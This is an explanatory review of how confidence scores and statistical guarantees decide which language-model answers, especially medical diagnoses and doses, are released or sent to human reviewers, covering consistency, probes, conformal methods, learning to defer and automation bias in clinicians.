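| 3 | 285 | 7 |
| 5 | 272 | 3 |
| 10 | 255 | 1 |

The software that compares diagnoses had an even larger effect on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the gate released 74% of cases with one program and 63% with another, and the diagnoses released with the first program were no more accurate than those released with the second. An operator who replaces that program therefore has to set the threshold again, as after changing the model.

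### Wrong diagnoses and wrong labels

With so few released errors, a handful of bad labels can change the result. In one case, the model consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the colon. The diagnosis matched the radiology report, but the test counted it as an error because the case was labeled diverticulitis. The case had that label because the hospital's coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis.

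Another language model graded the diagnoses, and Zhang and colleagues had physicians check 181 of the cases. The physicians disagreed with the grading model about whether the diagnosis was valid in 14 of them, or 7.7%. That is much higher than the error rates of 1.1% and 2.4% that the two gates appeared to achieve. The disagreements may have been mostly in difficult cases that the gates would have sent for review, but a hospital would want physicians to check every apparent error among the released cases and a good sample of the apparent successes.

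Some of the confident errors were real mistakes rather than bad labels. The researchers also tested a different open model, Qwen-3.5, on 990 cases from published case reports in ten specialties. Its accuracy was 72%, and the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.72, which was still higher than the token score's. The most accurate gate they found released 32% of the cases, and about 10% of those diagnoses were wrong.

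Physicians reviewed ten of the high-consistency errors. Some came from a difference in timing, where the model named the emergency that the patient arrived with, but the label was a cause that doctors found later. In others, the model repeatedly chose a familiar disease and overlooked the decisive evidence. For example, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

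### When the patient's history is missing

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the evidence is poor. They removed the main complaint and medical history from the instructions to the simulated patient, which then made up symptoms. The doctor model could still order the same tests and scans.

Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The consistency score also dropped sharply, but the token score barely changed. For pneumonia, the token score rose, staying above 0.90, while accuracy fell.

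The AUROC did not reflect this. It stayed broadly stable for the token score and rose slightly for consistency, to 0.875, because right diagnoses still tended to score higher than wrong ones. But the error rate of a gate with a fixed threshold also depends on the number of wrong diagnoses, which had risen from 52 to 164. If the token gate had released the same shares of right and wrong diagnoses as before (24% and 6%), it would have released about 94 right ones and 9 wrong ones, and its error rate would have risen from 2.4% to about 9%.

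The token score's failure makes sense because the score is conditioned on the patient's story, and the model has no record to check that story against. An invented story can point to a diagnosis as clearly as a true one. After a convincing account of a cough and fever, the model may assign a high probability to "pneumonia" even if the patient has neither symptom.

The advantage of repeated runs may be smaller outside the simulation. The simulated patient probably invented a somewhat different story each time, which would make the diagnoses disagree. A real patient who forgets to mention a medicine has usually sent one message, so every run would start from the same incomplete text and could reach the same wrong diagnosis.

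In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the information about a patient, asked for a diagnosis, and computed up to 27 confidence scores. All the samples for a given case and level started from the same partial record. A good score should rise as more information makes the diagnoses more accurate, so they measured the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the six levels.

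| Score, for Llama 3.1 | Exam cases | Synthetic consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Perplexity, as confidence | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Share of samples with the most common answer | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Both token scores and sampling agreement tracked accuracy well on the exam cases but much less reliably on the consultations. Each correlation is based on only six points, so the exact values are uncertain, but sampling agreement shows no clear advantage here. This supports the suspicion that it benefited from the changing stories in Zhang and colleagues' test.

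Ren and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. In one, the model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which its tokenizer splits into five pieces. The model was very unsure about the first piece, "Ant", but the rest were easy to predict after that, so the average probability was still 0.754. In the other, a patient reports only a fever. Several illnesses are plausible, but the model appears certain because it names flu, a common illness, nearly every time.

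In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option only 38% of the time, yet the probability it assigned to its chosen letter averaged 0.88. For GPT-4o-mini, the average was 0.91. These averages include questions where the models correctly chose the new option, so they do not show how confident the models were when they were wrong.

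Some models did better by this measure. Mistral 7B averaged 0.66, and Llama 3 8B averaged 0.28, close to the 0.25 that four equally likely options would produce. The Llama result needs caution because the study reports confident errors on more questions (82.8%) than errors of any kind (79.8%).

A system could instead check directly whether it has enough evidence. Ren and colleagues' own method looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and has a model mark each one as present, missing or contradicted in the patient's account. When a patient reported only stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the method gave a diagnosis of appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) keeps a token-based score but uses the probability that the model will answer rather than ask for more information, and trains that probability to match the model's success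 rate with the evidence it has.

### Sequence likelihood against a trained probe

A trained probe, like repeated runs, is an alternative to the token score, but it needs only one answer. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with sequence likelihood in *HARISSA*, using models small enough to run on a laptop or a local server. They first fine-tuned each model so that its internal state after answering would indicate whether the answer was right. The probe turned that state into a probability.

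In Alkiek and colleagues' tests, the "device" ran one model with 4 billion parameters, and the "server" had four models with 2 to 27 billion. A policy decided which model should answer or whether to reason at length first. The researchers then ranked the same final answers by each confidence score and sent the 10% with the lowest scores to a person.

On a set of general reasoning questions, the device got 11.3% of answers wrong before any review. The table shows the percentage of all questions that still had wrong answers after review.

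| How the gate chose the 10% | Wrong answers released | Share of reviewed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 10.2% | 11% |
| A confidence token the model learned to write | 7.9% | 34% |
| Sequence likelihood | 7.6% | 37% |
| Trained probe | 4.9% | 64% |

Sequence likelihood found about three times as many errors as random selection, and the probe found more than five times as many. The probe did best on five of the six combinations of task and setting. The exception was MedMCQA, a medical exam, on the server, where the probe left about one percentage point more errors than sequence likelihood, possibly because the policy had already used the probe to reject weak answers from the smaller models, so it had fewer errors left to find.

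The probe's advantage also required access to the model's internals and many graded questions. Alkiek and colleagues trained it on 10,178 questions for each medical exam, ten times as many as in the hospital's record. Without fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC on the MedQA medical exam was 0.12 lower.

The probe also did not make the medical answers safe to release. On MedQA, the device deferred 8.7% of the questions at its chosen threshold, and about 11% of the answers it released were wrong. On MedMCQA, it deferred 24% of the questions, and 23% of the answers it released were wrong.

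*Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, another comparison of small models, found a similar gap between token scores and a more elaborate score. On 4,497 items, the AUROC was 0.73 for the average token log-probability, 0.68 for the lowest token log-probability and 0.67 for the tokens of the final answer alone, compared with 0.86 for the paper's own score. Counting only the answer's tokens made the ranking worse here but helped a great deal in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, so an operator cannot assume that it will help.

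### Combining signals in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues tested whether several weak signals could be combined into one good score. Their models judged whether a text or video broke a given rule and, as with the exam letters, gave the whole answer in one token: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the rule was unclear.

A simple statistical model, trained on about 3,500 graded judgments of texts and 800 of videos, then predicted whether the digit was right. It used the probabilities of the most likely digits, the gap between the top two, the spread of the distribution, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had replied with a 2 or a 3.

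The table compares its AUROC with that of the best single token-based signal for five of the nine models.

| Model | Texts, best single signal | Texts, combined | Videos, best single signal | Videos, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
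| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On texts, the combined score helped most where the single signals were weakest. On videos the results were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the combined score was clearly worse. The smaller training set may have been one reason. Token probabilities were the most useful group of signals on texts for most models, since removing them raised costs the most.

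The researchers had also planned to use the probabilities of tokens in the model's written reasoning, but dropped the idea because asking for reasoning "inflated confidence and harmed calibration". This agrees with Welch and colleagues' finding for models that answer questions about images. The effect occurred here even though the final answer was only one digit.

### A missed error that counts twice

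Bachar and colleagues report large savings from the combined score, but their cost formula exaggerates them. If C is the cost of a review and L the loss from a missed error, the cost of running a gate is

L × errors missed + C × cases reviewed

Releasing everything costs L × all errors. Subtracting that from the gate's cost gives the change that the gate makes:

C × cases reviewed − L × errors caught

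The paper describes its formula as a cost relative to releasing everything, but the formula is

L × errors missed + C × cases reviewed − L × errors caught

The paper's formula counts a missed error twice, because the error adds L and also removes the credit of L for catching it. This halves the probability of error above which a review is worthwhile. With the paper's cost-loss ratio of 0.64, the cutoff should be 64%, but the formula puts it at 32%.

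The published results for GPT-4o-mini on texts are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts. The test set had about 900 judgments, 150 of them wrong. The last column counts each missed error as 1 unit and each review as 0.64 units.

| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
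| Combined score | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

The paper reports a cost of $38 for the combined gate, compared with $127 for releasing everything, a saving of 70%. If each missed error is counted once, the saving is about 7%. The single-signal gate costs far more than releasing everything. The combined score is still much better than the single signal, and it might save more if its threshold were chosen using the corrected formula.

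A ratio of 0.64 is also very far from high stakes, since an operator using it would release an answer that has just a 40% chance of being right. If a dangerous dose is as bad as 200 reviews, the ratio is 0.005, or 128 times lower. Results from this moderation setting can show whether a combined score ranks answers better, but the savings are not relevant to a hospital's decision.

### How costly an error these gates could tolerate

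The studies used different tasks and thresholds, but the cost-loss rule makes their gates comparable. The last column of the table shows, for each gate, how much a missed error must cost before reviewing everything becomes cheaper than using the gate.

| Gate | Coverage | Error rate among released answers | A missed error must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedic notes, verification step | 72% | 15.6% | 6 reviews |
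| Published case reports, consistency over five runs | 32% | 10.1% | 10 reviews |
| Reasoning questions, sequence likelihood | 90% | 8.4% | 12 reviews |
| Moderation of texts, combined score (GPT-4o-mini) | 84% | 6.0% | 17 reviews |
| Reasoning questions, trained probe | 90% | 5.4% | 18 reviews |
| Hospital cases, token score | 22.5% | 2.4% | 41 reviews |
| Medical exam, letter's probability (GPT-4o) | 72% | 2.0% | 50 reviews |
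| Hospital cases, consistency over five runs | 49% | 1.1% | 91 reviews |
| Hospital cases, consistency over ten runs | 46% | 0.4% | 255 reviews |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table does not rank the scores. For example, consistency over five runs appears near both the top and the bottom, with a limit of 10 reviews for published case reports and 91 for common hospital conditions. Comparisons within a task are more informative, and in those the sequence likelihood or token score has a lower limit than its competitor.

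Stricter thresholds would raise some of these limits but require more reviews. They could not do so indefinitely for the consistency score on the hospital cases, where even the strictest threshold Zhang and colleagues tried released some errors.

Only the last gate would be good enough if a missed error were as bad as 200 reviews. That result depends on a single wrong diagnosis among the 255 cases it released. If one more had been wrong, the gate would have released only about 128 cases per error, fewer than the 200 needed to pass.

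## What statistical guarantees can and cannot add

The ten-run consistency gate released 255 hospital cases with one wrong diagnosis, an error rate of 0.4%. But a gate with a true error rate of 1.2% would do at least that well about 19% of the time by luck. Statistical methods for choosing a threshold account for such luck and can support a claim such as "we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong", provided that future cases resemble the graded ones.

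### From a record to an upper bound

Suppose a gate with a fixed threshold releases *n* graded answers, of which *k* are wrong. The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* is the highest true error rate that would produce *k* or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. This bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

With no errors, the bound R solves

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05

If 1% of released answers were wrong, a run of 299 right answers would occur just under 5% of the time, so 299 error-free cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Each error found raises the number of cases needed.

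| Errors found | Released cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The five-run gate released 272 cases, three of them wrong, which gives an upper bound of 2.8% on its error rate. The gate is therefore sure to beat reviewing everything only if a missed error is less than 35 times as bad as a review. The observed rate would put that limit at 91 times. For the ten-run gate, the bound is 1.8% and the limit falls from 255 times to 54. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer clinical agent that got four of its 269 most confident diagnoses wrong, for a bound of 3.4%. Even these bounds are too low if the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

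A target of 0.1% suits an operator who considers a missed error as bad as 1,000 reviews. The 2,995 cases it requires must be released cases, so a gate with 50% coverage needs about 6,000 graded cases, and one with the hospital token gate's coverage of 22.5% needs about 13,300. Even a gate with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing the test by releasing 2,995 cases without an error. A hospital that already reviews every answer can collect the grades as part of that review, but it has to keep the same model until it has enough.

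### Choosing among several thresholds

An operator who wants to choose the threshold from the same graded cases can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the score, then grade a random sample of the cases that the gate will face.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the grades.
3. At each threshold, count the released answers and the errors among them, and compute the upper bound.
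4. Choose the lowest threshold that meets the target after a correction for the number of thresholds tried. If none does, send every case to a person.

Say the hospital grades 1,000 new answers using a finer-grained score, and its target is an error rate of at most 5%.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound for one threshold | Upper bound corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
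| 0.99 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.97 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 450 | 14 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 29 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 7.2% |

Going by the observed rates, the hospital would choose 0.90, although the true rate there could easily be above 5%.

The correction is necessary because every extra threshold is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The real figure is lower because the sets of released answers overlap, but can still be well above 5%. *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, which leaves 1.25% for each of the four. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used the same principle in an early method for guaranteeing a classifier's error rate. In this example, the corrected test selects the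 0.97 threshold and releases 300 answers. Testing more thresholds requires more data. With 20, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 597 error-free cases, compared with 299 for a single threshold.

*Fixed-sequence testing* is often less wasteful. The operator tests the strictest threshold first, then the next strictest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% as long as the order doesn't depend on the graded data, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learn then Test*. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, it selects 0.95 and releases 450 answers.

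A very strict starting threshold, however, might release only ten cases. Even if all ten were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 26%, and testing would stop immediately. The hospital should start at a threshold that it expects to release enough cases, or use several starting points and divide the 5% among them.

### How often uncorrected thresholds fail

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured what happens when an operator skips the statistical allowance. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered medical exam questions, and its confidence score came from the token probabilities of the four options. They set a target error rate of 15% and split the data 100 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

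| Rule for choosing the threshold | Answers released | Splits that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate at most 15% | 62% | 72% |
| Lin and Dong's rule, which controls the average error rate in large samples | 55% | 9% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound at most 15% | 48% | 2% |

The first rule fails so often because it picks the loosest threshold that appears to meet the target, and chance often makes that threshold look better than it is.

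*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used fixed-sequence testing with language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The judge sees five examples of an annotator's choices and assigns a token probability to each verdict. The score is the average of these probabilities over five simulated annotators. When GPT-4 Turbo judged chatbot answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the probability of a single verdict.

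Jung and colleagues' full system started with a cheap judge, passed less confident cases to stronger ones, and abstained if none was confident enough. They wanted it to agree with the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time on pairs of summaries. They used 500 graded pairs to set the thresholds and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and judged 56% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo with a threshold based on the observed agreement rate judged 58%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

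They also tested a threshold based on the model's unadjusted confidence. When the target was 85% agreement on chatbot answers, this method accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85, and it met the target in only 0.1% of splits. The statistical procedure clearly adds something to raw probabilities. But the target was agreement about preferences, and a 10% error rate would be far too high for doses.

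### What conformal methods promise

*Conformal prediction*, which Xin and colleagues used to keep the right exam option in 90% of cases, uses graded cases to turn a score into a set of possible answers. A gate has to release a single answer, so *conformal risk control*, which limits the average of a chosen loss, suits it better. For a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, the method selects the loosest threshold at which

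(total loss on n graded cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

One suitable loss is 1 for a case that is both released without review and wrong, and 0 otherwise. The calculation adds 1 to the total loss on the graded cases, which assumes the worst about the next case. With 1,000 graded cases and a target of 1%, the gate may therefore release at most nine wrong answers. If it released only 100 answers, those nine errors would be 9% of them. The 1% target applies to all questions, but the patients at risk are those who receive an unchecked answer.

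The retained error rate doesn't fit the method, because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a version that does cover the retained error rate, with a limit of

target + 2 × max(target, 1 − target) × E[K] / (n + 1)

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one graded case is removed, and E[K] is its average. Angelopoulos expects K to be small for a score that ranks answers reasonably well. Even if E[K] is only 1, the extra term with 1,000 graded cases is about 0.2 percentage points. That hardly matters for a target of 15%, but it raises a target of 0.1% to about 0.3%.

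*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal guarantees also hold on average over the graded samples an operator might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that misses the target. The upper bound limits the chance of this, so it is more useful to a hospital that sets its threshold once.

### When no threshold qualifies

None of these procedures makes the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the score ranks answers poorly, meeting the guarantee requires deferring more cases to humans, sometimes all of them.

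Shen's certified-deferral study tested verbalized confidence, not token probabilities, in 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each model, it used 200 graded questions from a school science test and 200 from TruthfulQA. The procedure combined Clopper–Pearson bounds with Bonferroni correction and assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the graded ones. At a target error rate of 20%, three of the 22 model-test pairs qualified.

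| Model and test | Released | Error rate, released answers | Error rate, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

In the first two rows, the guarantee mostly reflects the model's overall accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model would have met the target on science without a gate.

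No combination qualified at a target of 10%, partly because the samples were small. The models' stated confidence took about 20 distinct values on average, so each threshold had to pass a test at the 0.25% level. To pass, a set of 200 released answers could include at most eight errors, and even the best model would be expected to make about 16.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) uses semantic entropy as its score, which measures how widely ten sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Dong and Shinnou assumed that the model stayed fixed and that graded and future cases were interchangeable. On trivia, with a 10% target, all seven open models qualified in all 100 splits, with average coverage between 52% and 99.9%. With a 5% target and Clopper–Pearson bounds, four models qualified in every split,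 with coverage of 57% to 72%, while Vicuna 7B failed to qualify in 99. On common-sense questions, where Vicuna 7B was wrong 41% of the time, it never qualified at 5% and failed to qualify in 66 splits at 10%.

The proof does not fully cover these results. It uses Bonferroni correction, but the published algorithm tests every observed score at the full significance level and keeps the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. The trivia grades are also a weak point, because software graded answers by their similarity to a reference and may have accepted some wrong ones. A guarantee based on these grades limits disagreement with the software, not the number of wrong answers.

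With a 5% error target on common-sense questions, Vicuna 13B failed to qualify in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, its average test error was 5.5%, above the target. Even a correctly implemented guarantee allows this, because it limits false approvals as a share of all attempts, including those that end in refusal, so most approvals can be false if approvals are rare. A hospital that tests ten models and keeps the only one that passes has the same problem unless it corrects for the ten attempts.

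The clearest failure of token scores is in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where a model with 4 billion parameters diagnosed 551 emergency cases. With a target of 98% accuracy, agreement across five runs could release 61% of the cases without human review. The geometric mean of the diagnosis's token probabilities could release none, even before correcting for sampling error.

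Token probabilities did much better when Qiu and colleagues hid the diagnosis and had the same model rate, on a five-level scale, whether the evidence collected was sufficient. A score computed from the probabilities of the five ratings released 60% of the cases at the same target, using only one run. If neither this score nor five-run agreement qualifies, their procedure sends every case to a clinician, as it did for cases from many specialties and for records with missing imaging.

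Smaller differences in ranking also affect coverage. In Lin and Dong's medical test with Llama, replacing the top option's probability with a measure of spread across all four options raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.75 and coverage at the same 15% target from 51% to 55%. When they tightened the target to 5%, average coverage over two models fell to 10%, and in 22% of splits no threshold qualified.

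### Whose risk the promise covers

The guarantee covers the average error rate over a long run of released cases, so it can hold even when a subgroup has a much higher error rate. For example, four of the five errors released at a threshold of 0.97 could be among just 20 answers about children. The guarantee also doesn't give the chance that a particular child's dose is right.

The guarantee also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. Shen applied thresholds chosen on science questions to TruthfulQA, and all five models exceeded the 20% target, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B released 96% of its answers, and about half of those were wrong.

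When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, their system still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. But the judges and the kind of task stayed the same, so this was a much milder change than Shen's. The theory did not guarantee success in either case.

An adversary can create a far worse shift. In content moderation, a spammer who finds one harmful message that the model approves with high confidence can send it 10,000 times. The error rate on those messages is 100%, however rare such mistakes were in the graded sample. The guarantee also stops applying when the model is updated.

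### Weighting, grouping and auditing

Operators can repair some of these weaknesses, but doing so requires more graded cases. If the mix of cases changes in a known way, they can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graded cases concern children, but children will make up half of future cases. Each child's case then gets a weight of 5 and each adult's a weight of 0.56, which leaves the sample about as informative as 360 equally weighted cases. Weighting doesn't help if the graded cases lack a kind of question entirely, or if the model's accuracy on a given kind of question has changed.

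Subgroups need separate guarantees. To show with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 released cases with no errors. To show this for each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten claims are true, it needs 528 error-free released cases per group, or 5,280 in total. Rare groups could take years to reach 528, and the hospital would have to keep reviewing all their cases until then.

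Neither method detects an unexpected change, so someone has to keep checking a random sample of the answers the gate releases. Patients' complaints can't replace this check, because many patients won't know an answer was wrong. The cases sent for review can't replace it either, because their error rate differs from that of the released answers.

Suppose the gate releases 10,000 answers a month, pharmacists check 100 of them, and four errors trigger an alarm. If the true error rate is 1%, a false alarm will occur in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, the alarm has a 74% chance of going off in the first month. By the end of that month, patients will have received about 500 wrong answers instead of 100.

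That audit uses only 1% of the reviews that the gate saves. Showing each month that the error rate is below 0.1% would take at least 2,995 checks, or 30% of the reviews saved. If those checks found one error, about 4,740 would be needed.

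## What reviewers and working systems show

The calculations so far count a case as safe once it reaches a reviewer. But reviewers miss errors and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. A gate's value therefore depends on how much better reviewers are than the model at the cases the gate sends them.

### A rule for fallible reviewers

Let q be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, and h the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. As before, C is the cost of a review and L the loss from a wrong answer. Releasing the answer costs q × L on average, while reviewing it costs C + h × L. Review is cheaper when

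q × L > C + h × L, or q − h > C / L

With perfect reviewers, h is zero and this rule becomes the earlier one. A confidence score at best estimates q, but this rule also depends on h.

Accounting for reviewers' errors can make a gate easier to justify without making it safer. The five-run consistency gate on hospital cases had an error rate of 1.1% among released answers. If reviewers are perfect, reviewing those answers is worthwhile once a missed error is as bad as doing 91 reviews. If doctors would leave 0.6% of the answers wrong, that threshold rises to 200 reviews, even though the gate gives patients the same number of wrong answers.

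The questions a model answers least confidently may also be the hardest for people. For example, a hospital's pharmacists might do very well on easy questions and badly on hard ones.

| Score | Answers | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 500 | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| 0.90 | 300 | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| 0.70 | 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

If a missed error counts as 1 unit of loss and a review as 0.1, releasing everything without review gives a loss of 200 units. The ordinary rule sends the two lower groups to a pharmacist, which would reduce the loss to 80 units if reviewers were perfect. With these pharmacists, the loss is 192 units: 50 from the reviews, 30 from errors in the released group, and 112 from errors that remain after review. The 500 reviews therefore reduce the loss by 8 units, compared with 120 for perfect reviewers.

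The corrected rule sends only the middle group for review, for a total of 182 units. It releases the 200 least confident answers because reviewing them would cost 20 units and prevent only 10 errors. No hospital should send patients answers that are wrong 55% of the time, and the rule allows this only because its two options are release and pharmacist review. A specialist who cost four times as much as a pharmacist would still be worth consulting if their review reduced the error rate in this group to 5%.

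### Images that both people and the model get wrong

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A group of image models scored each photograph to judge whether it contained an animal, and the gate deferred the 1% with scores in an uncertain range. The models were right on 97.8% of the photographs the gate kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

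The researchers then asked 198 people, recruited online, to judge 80 deferred images, half of which the models had classified wrongly. Without seeing the models' answers, people were right on 66.3% of the images the models had classified correctly. On the images the models had got wrong, where help was needed, people were right only 50.5% of the time, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing.

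If those rates held for all the deferred images, people would be right about 60% of the time, two percentage points more often than the models. Under the corrected rule, having one such person review a case would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least as bad as having to do about 50 reviews. Experts might do better, and the gain for an actual hospital could be much larger. But the hospital would have to measure that gain on deferred cases, because a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to it.

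### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train the gate on people's performance as well as the model's. The training data contain the right answer to each past case, the model's answer and a person's answer. If c is the cost-loss ratio, the gate pays these penalties:

| Decision | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Defer to the person | c | c + 1 |

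The average penalty is q for releasing a case and c + h for deferring it. The corrected rule therefore minimizes the average penalty by deferring when q − h is greater than c.

As Bondi and colleagues describe this work, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed selective deferral to improve a classifier's accuracy and fairness. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a loss function for training one model both to predict and to defer. Ordinary training methods need a smooth substitute for the number of errors, which changes in jumps and so cannot be minimized directly. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute is *consistent*, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule if there are enough data.

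A hospital could keep its token score and add a second model that predicts reviewers' errors, but the data for that model is hard to get. If the pharmacist who reviews an answer also supplies the grade, the pharmacist will never be recorded as wrong, so estimating h requires a second, independent judgment of the same cases.

Evidence from real readers is still thin. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. It treated the radiologists as one pooled expert because they had read different images. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the pooled expert 91.9%, and the expert with AI assistance 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. It beat both the AI and the expert on two larger sets of X-rays, but there the researchers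 had simulated the AI's answers.

Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the gate had a third option, to defer the case and show the radiologist the AI's output. That gate deferred 38% of the cases. A version given only the condition to check for, without the image or the AI's probability, did just as well, so a fixed list assigning each condition to the AI, the radiologist, or both might have been enough. A hospital should try the equivalent list of question types before building anything more complicated.

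*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another kind of guidance for reviewers. When a language model defers a diagnosis, it also writes out the main reasons for and against it. Whether this guidance lowers h depends on how reviewers respond.

### What people do with deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues varied what participants saw beside each image. Telling them that the model had deferred raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully at images they knew to be difficult. Showing them the model's answer lowered accuracy, which across conditions was 57.8% with the answer and 60.2% without it.

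When the model's answer was right, it raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message, but when it was wrong, it lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. People already agreed with most of the right answers, so the wrong ones had more chances to change their minds. A pharmacist who starts from the model's draft may be misled in the same way. Working out the dose before seeing the draft would guard against this but would slow each review.

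Deferral was less helpful in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 259 clinicians. It used the records of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. These patients can have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition needs its own treatment. Clinicians first treated three patients without AI. Then one group saw all of an AI model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead. The table covers decisions for which the second group saw that message.

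| | No AI | AI predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral implied nothing about the patient's condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean the disease was absent, or may have been distracted by the predictions still on the screen. The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

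Clinicians working alone missed 31% of needed treatments, and a retrospective test would have assumed the same rate for deferred cases. The actual rate for those cases was 42%. Deferral was still much better than acting on the withheld predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking at the true diagnoses, so the study measured how clinicians respond to deferral and did not test any confidence score.

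The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Participants in the Serengeti task answered one question per image, while clinicians made three decisions per patient, often with AI input on some of them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for people with more expertise. In Jabbour and colleagues' exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

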